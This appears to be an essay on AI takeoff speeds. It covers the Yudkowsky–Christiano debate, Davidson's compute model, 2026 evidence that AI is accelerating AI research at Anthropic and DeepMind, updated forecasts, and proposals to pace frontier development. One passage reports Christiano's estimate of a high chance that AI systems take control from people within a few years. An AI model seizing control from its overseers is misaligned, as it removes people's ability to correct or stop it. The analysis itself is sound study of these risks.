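These are good reasons to doubt world output as a warning, but they do less to show that AI progress itself will be sudden. To support that claim, he returned to chimpanzees and humans. Human brains needed few new genes, and a design selected for chipping handaxes was general enough to build nuclear plants. Christiano had answered in 2018 that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could go unused for a long time. AI companies look for usefulness directly, so they would probably find such changes early.

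*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts numbers on the comparison with evolution. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, too short for a four-year doubling. But the essay points out that there is no reason for the two histories to run at proportional speeds, and it ends up giving the analogy little weight.

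Christiano expected machines that were mediocre at self-improvement to come before machines that were great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or an hour, because a chain reaction behaves very differently at a *k* of 0.999 and at 1.001. His point is fair for a loop that runs without people, but while people still do much of the research, a slightly better machine speeds it up only slightly, as in the crossover example.

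The new definition made it easier to say who believed what. Christiano put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff by his criterion fell about four points after the debate, to 69%. A small survey asked readers to place themselves on a scale from 1 (strongly with Christiano) to 9 (strongly with Yudkowsky), and the median moved from 5 to 7.

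It was harder to find a test for the next few years, because both men predicted fairly steady growth for the time being. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. By their original criterion, a completed four-year doubling would prove Christiano right while people still had time to act, but Yudkowsky could be proved right only by the one-year doubling or the disaster he expected instead.

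### Davidson's three years

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI risk, Tom Davidson modeled how long takeoff would last. He measured it from the time when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to the time when it could do all of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

The model's main quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its chips and switches to an algorithm that needs a third as much computation, its effective compute becomes six times as large. Davidson estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to get from 20% to 100%, and how quickly effective compute would grow.

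Effective compute grows faster once AI helps with the research. In an example with invented figures, AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to perform all tasks. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, this takes four years. If automated research raises the annual increase to a hundredfold after the first year, the remaining factor of 1,000 takes another year and a half, so the takeoff lasts two and a half years.

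*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's probabilities, assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff lasts less than | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% |

He described the three-month figure as especially fragile. The middle column shows a faster takeoff because he expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. By the time AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work, it would already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, which would have sped up progress.

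*Davidson on takeoff speeds* adds that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of the end of this period. The essay compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. By the report's numbers, a "slow" takeoff would last a few years, whereas Bostrom had used the term for one lasting decades.

Davidson's median of three years is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff in Christiano's definition. Davidson counted tasks that AI *could* readily do, but world output rises only when businesses use AI to do them. If companies took two or three years to adopt each advance, superintelligence might come before world output had doubled over a four-year period, and a takeoff that was gradual in the laboratory would count as fast under Christiano's definition.

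### When preparation pays

People who have a forecast of how fast AI will advance still have to decide what to do first. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared the value of doing the same work earlier or later, assuming that people would be working on existential risks for decades.

One reason to wait is that people understand distant problems poorly, so they may spend years on a danger that turns out to be different from what they expected. The other considerations favour starting early. A small change of course is easier before a field has committed to a direction, and people who improve their skills or recruit colleagues early benefit for longer. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that each step needs the results of the one before. A project with four such two-year steps takes eight years, however many people join near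 the end.

The gain from recruiting can be large. Suppose a researcher can either work on a problem directly or first spend two years training three others. Over ten years, working alone produces ten years of research, while training first produces eight years from each of four people, or 32 in total. If only two years remain, training first produces no research. It is the better choice when more than about two years and eight months remain.

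Ord concluded that people should do more of this early work on direction, skills and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. The Singularity Institute's history gives his argument some support. In 2001 it began designing Flare, a programming language for its seed AI, along with detailed plans for the mind it would write in that language. That work assumed that programmers would design a mind by hand, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* reports no known promising work that built on it. But the organisation and its people were still there when AI took a different form.

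But Ord's advice depends on having the decade. He addressed this in *Broad timelines* (2026), arguing that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing one. He had hesitated to write another book because it would take about five years to have any effect. He put the chance of AI transforming the world within that time at one in five, which left the book with 80% of its expected value. Before that discount, it had to be only 25% more valuable than work with immediate results to be worth writing. He thought the same reasoning often favoured founding an organisation or a new field. His example was AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field when they met about ten years earlier and which had since grown to hundreds of people.

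Ord also saw good reasons to hedge against an early date, when the world would be least prepared and few people would have worked on the problem. One reader of the essay thought he had not gone far enough, arguing that work on an early transition achieves more because an early transition is more dangerous. The reader added that such work usually remains useful if the transition comes late, while work aimed at a late transition tends to help less if it comes early. Ord gave a one in five chance that the transition would come within five years. Ignoring any benefit that carries over, an hour spent preparing for that case is the better choice only if it would do more than four times as much good there as an hour spent preparing for a later transition would do in a later one.

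## Visible progress arrives, 2025 to December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter *Understanding AI* reported that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. In July 2025, AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest on which Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet in 2021.

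The public had noticed AI well before the proof. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. AI companies were also using AI to write much of their code. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's managers put their company's share above 90% if scripts and experimental code are counted.

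The economy has changed much less. World output grew by about 3% a year in the early 2020s and has not departed from that pace, whereas Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires about 19% a year for four years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, although hiring had stalled. AI may be affecting office work. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* describes a finding by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. Most of the gap came from hires that companies never made, and the researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

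These measures test different things. The proof shows that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work when a computer can check the result, but not that it can choose a good research question or judge a messy experiment. The number of users shows that people have had a chance to see what AI can do. The share of code shows how far machines have taken over one part of AI research. Output and employment depend on how quickly businesses reorganise, and More expected this to be slow. Low growth in 2026 fits both a slow takeoff that has yet to begin and Yudkowsky's prediction that output would hardly change until the end.

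### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

None of this shows whether AI is speeding up AI research, since most of that research happens inside a few companies. One of them, Anthropic, let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, work with its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

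The blogger Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into a single capability score. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

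Part of this acceleration was invisible from outside. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once in the spring and otherwise continued at its old rate. This matters for the question of warning because people inside the company are best placed to see a loop closing.

Progress can speed up without AI's help if people invent a better training method. Epoch AI, a research group, had found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Those models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change at Anthropic, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to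 AI. It stressed that this share was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Staff gave more dramatic figures in informal polls, where those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them with little thought. It had reason to be careful, because in its early 2025 trial software developers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, returning developers took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though neither result clearly differed from zero. The true benefit may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the trial. But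 METR had also found that developers' estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that it still implies each researcher gets more than twice as much done. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and not all of Kwa's colleagues agreed.

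Even a correct figure for productivity would overstate the effect on progress, because AI research also needs computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. If progress depends equally on labour and chips, rising with the square root of each, then staff who become 12 times as productive speed up progress about 3.5 times with the same chips. Doubling the pace takes a fourfold gain in productivity. An overall doubling, if METR is right, is therefore a much bigger change than each engineer working twice as fast.

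The public has to take much of this on trust, because METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team did not entirely agree on how to read the data. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025.

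Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research at each level of automation. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. But it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

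### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Five days after METR's report, the group brought its forecasts forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. This figure follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

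The group's main milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. All the forecasters now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

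| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
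| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just predicted poorly. In August, even its fastest assumptions implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues then kept the few simulated histories that matched the new figure and discarded the rest. This is a legitimate way to learn from an unexpected result if the model is basically right, but otherwise the remaining histories may have matched for the wrong reasons.

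The group's forecasts had also moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group's new date for superintelligence was 2034. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. These forecasters were at least responding to evidence, whereas Yudkowsky's forecast for 2005 to 2020 had hardly moved from one year to the next. But their dates had moved by several years within eleven months and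 could easily move again.

Other people who follow the field closely expected a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and warned against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer. In August, before METR's report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had told the podcast host Patel that he expected AI to take over AI research completely in about 2030 or 2031. He thought AI would probably be better than people at every job within a year of that.

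Christiano's change of mind is the most striking because he had argued for a slow takeoff in 2018 and 2021. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Two recent developments had moved him a lot: how well AI was doing on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding. He said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

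*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures he gave the same month. He saw a high risk that AI systems would take control from people within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be like "a coin flip". He made clear that such numbers are one person's opinion and are not based on a model or a set of past cases.

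If superintelligence arrived within a year, world output would not have time to double over four years first, so takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition unless the economy took years to respond. But AI test scores have risen for years without any sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky described.

### Signs of a weaker loop

Google DeepMind concluded in an October 2026 report that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of the changes. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an AI agent had grown from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff.

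DeepMind's capability index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. The later rate was about 1.3 times the earlier one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A doubling would have meant about 0.18 points a month. The low end of what METR thought plausible for Anthropic was also 1.3 times, so the two laboratories' results are closer than they appear from their summaries. DeepMind's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater investment and computing power.

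In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Something may have changed in six weeks, and Google had released further models. But an executive's impression in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

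Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who generally expects technology to advance quickly, wrote in September 2026 that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and acknowledged that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters had before him.

In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, each improvement must lead to one more for the reaction to sustain itself. Naam's estimate implies that each now leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 more. At the higher figure, 100 improvements by people lead to 20 more, which lead to four more, and so on, totaling 125, so AI adds at most 25% to progress. By the same simple calculation, METR's finding of a roughly 1.7-fold speed-up means that each improvement leads to about 0.4 more. This is well above Naam's range, but the loop would still die out without people. If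 the figure stayed at 0.4, progress would remain faster than before but would not become an explosion. For that, the figure would have to keep rising, as it presumably did while Claude's share of the work Anthropic lets it lead grew from under 1% to 26%.

Naam relied partly on records of research tasks inside OpenAI. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, and results for July alone were similar to those for January through July combined. On METR's coding tests, a leading model had succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam accepted that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thought a gap this large should make people distrust forecasts based on benchmarks.

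Long projects are much harder than short tasks because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 steps, each with an 86% chance of success, and any failure ruins it, only about 5% of projects succeed. Raising the chance to 98% per step would raise the share that succeed to about 67%, so a modest gain in reliability could suddenly make AI far more useful. Real projects are more forgiving, since a human or AI researcher can notice a mistake and try again. The flat results at OpenAI may also partly reflect staff giving the models harder work as they improved.

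### How much improvement research buys

Researchers now usually give *r*, the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, instead of the difficulty factor, *d*, which compares the work needed for successive doublings of capability. Capability here means the quality of AI software, measured so that software with twice the capability can do twice as much research on the same chips.

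If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. In general, *n* doublings of effort bring *rn* doublings of capability, so one doubling of capability takes 1/*r* doublings of effort. Total effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) each time capability doubles. The effort for each new doubling grows by the same factor, which gives

*d* = 2^(1/*r*).

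The condition for an explosion, *d* below 2, is therefore the same as *r* above 1.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, for the value at the time when AI takes over the research. The table applies these values, along with 0.7 and 1 for comparison, to machines whose first doubling takes six months. The six-month figure is invented.

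| *r* | *d* | Time for five doublings, or 32-fold | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.66 | 49 years | no end |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 4.9 years | no end |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 years | no end |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 2.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.6 | 1.21 | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

The range runs from near-stagnation to an explosion that ends in little more than a year, so the central estimate leaves the outcome very uncertain. *r* may also change, because software has physical limits and improvements should get harder to find as it approaches them. Software will never reach the infinity calculated in the last column, but several doublings in a year or two would be enough to transform AI.

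The estimates vary so much partly because researchers disagree about what counts as research effort. When growth is steady, *r* is the logarithmic growth rate of software quality divided by that of effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year. If effort means the number of researchers, and this doubles each year, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and an explosion is possible. But if effort means computing power for experiments, and this grows 4.5-fold a year, as the paper estimates that training compute does, the same progress gives an *r* of log 3 / log 4.5, or about 0.7.

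### Chips for experiments

Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, so AI researchers might spend their time waiting for chips. In the square-root example, progress depends equally on labour and chips. If the chips stay the same, AI researchers who become twice as capable raise the effective research effort by only 41%. To keep speeding up, they need each doubling to take less than 1.41 times as much work as the last. This requires *r* to be above 2, so a value of 1.2 would no longer be enough.

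But better software also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the chips it already has. If an improvement halves the computation needed to train a given model, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of that size. Labour and experiments then both double, and *r* again only has to be above 1. This helps less if researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones. In that case, as long as companies keep making their best models larger, each important experiment still needs a lot of computation, and the computation saved by better software goes into larger models instead of more experiments.

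Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. But when they accounted for the growing size of the best AI models, extra labour achieved little without extra computing power. Ten years of data from four companies are too little to decide between the two results, and human researchers never outnumbered chips as AI researchers might.

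In its investigation, METR found no sign that a shortage of data, new ideas or computing power for experiments would prevent further progress within 12 months. But it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed this analysis from the public version. The gap between the staff's twelvefold estimate and the twofold rise in progress has two possible explanations. Either the staff greatly overestimate their productivity, or something other than labour, most likely chips, already keeps much of the gain from speeding up progress.

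### Work that cannot wait for AI

The Forethought paper accepts that if AI will soon do most research, some hard problems are best left to it. But the paper argues that other problems will arrive too early for that, or have solutions that people can put in place only beforehand.

According to the paper, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research that AI could do grows about 25-fold. As long as AI does little of the research, this growth hardly changes the total. But if AI contributes as much as people do one year and both trends continue, the total will be about 13 times as large a year later. The paper expects this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The 25-fold figure reflects more efficient software and a larger stock of chips, so the forecast depends on these trends continuing for some years.

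People would not speed up along with technology. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper also compares this to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but elections, treaties and court cases would still take about as long as they do now.

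An agreement to share power is the paper's clearest example of work that can't wait. Several countries and companies might accept limits on whoever builds superintelligence first while any of them could still lose the race, but the winner would have little reason to sign afterwards. Forethought therefore wants governments to spread data centres and chip production across several democratic countries now, and to ensure that the people who will control the most powerful AI are competent and accountable. It also suggests building AI tools for forecasting and negotiation before leaders need them, and removing rules that needlessly keep governments from using AI.

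Some of the paper's other proposals look easier to postpone, such as starting to design laws on the rights of digital minds and on property in space. A capable AI could probably draft such laws in an afternoon, so there is less to gain from drafting them today. Getting countries to take the subject seriously and agree on anything would take much longer, and AI might not speed that up much. Similarly, the safety team in the earlier example about waiting for a sign could leave the calculations until AI can do them, but should recruit people, win trust and get permission before then.

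### Slowing the frontier

Some people now propose slowing AI down to allow more time to prepare. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that delay would make things worse. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for laboratories to slow the rate at which they improve their models, though he opposes a general pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside laboratories, and let governments block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

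He also announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one-sixteenth of the delay. Such a large gap is plausible because smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company will know more about how to train the model well when it starts. Delaying one training run therefore postpones dangerous capabilities much less than delaying the research behind it would.

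The proposed wait between models might do more, because it acts on the loop itself. In an example with invented figures, AI-led research produces a new model after 12 months, and each later model takes half as long as the last. Ten models take about two years. If the law adds three months after each one, they take about four and a half years, and models are always at least three months apart. The wait adds a quarter to the time for the first model, but it quadruples the time for a model that takes a month to build. Like the fixed delays in More's argument from 1998, the wait would turn an explosion into steady growth, but only if companies could not avoid it by making many small improvements that each fall below the threshold for a "much stronger" model.

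A rule like this works best if everyone follows it. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, partly because they could not do so safely later. If a laboratory builds a very dangerous model and then stops, a rival government may steal it, leaving the laboratory in a close race with someone less careful. He wants better security and better ways of judging risk in place before then, while the models are less valuable to steal. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

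In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect, much as More did, that people and organisations will determine how quickly the world changes, rather than the capability of AI. They consider AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which is useful whether superintelligence comes soon, late or never.

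Flat output figures support them so far, as does the contrast between a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a 15-minute research task that still goes wrong one time in five. But slow institutions also worry Forethought, because the same courts and parliaments would have to respond to whatever the laboratories produce.
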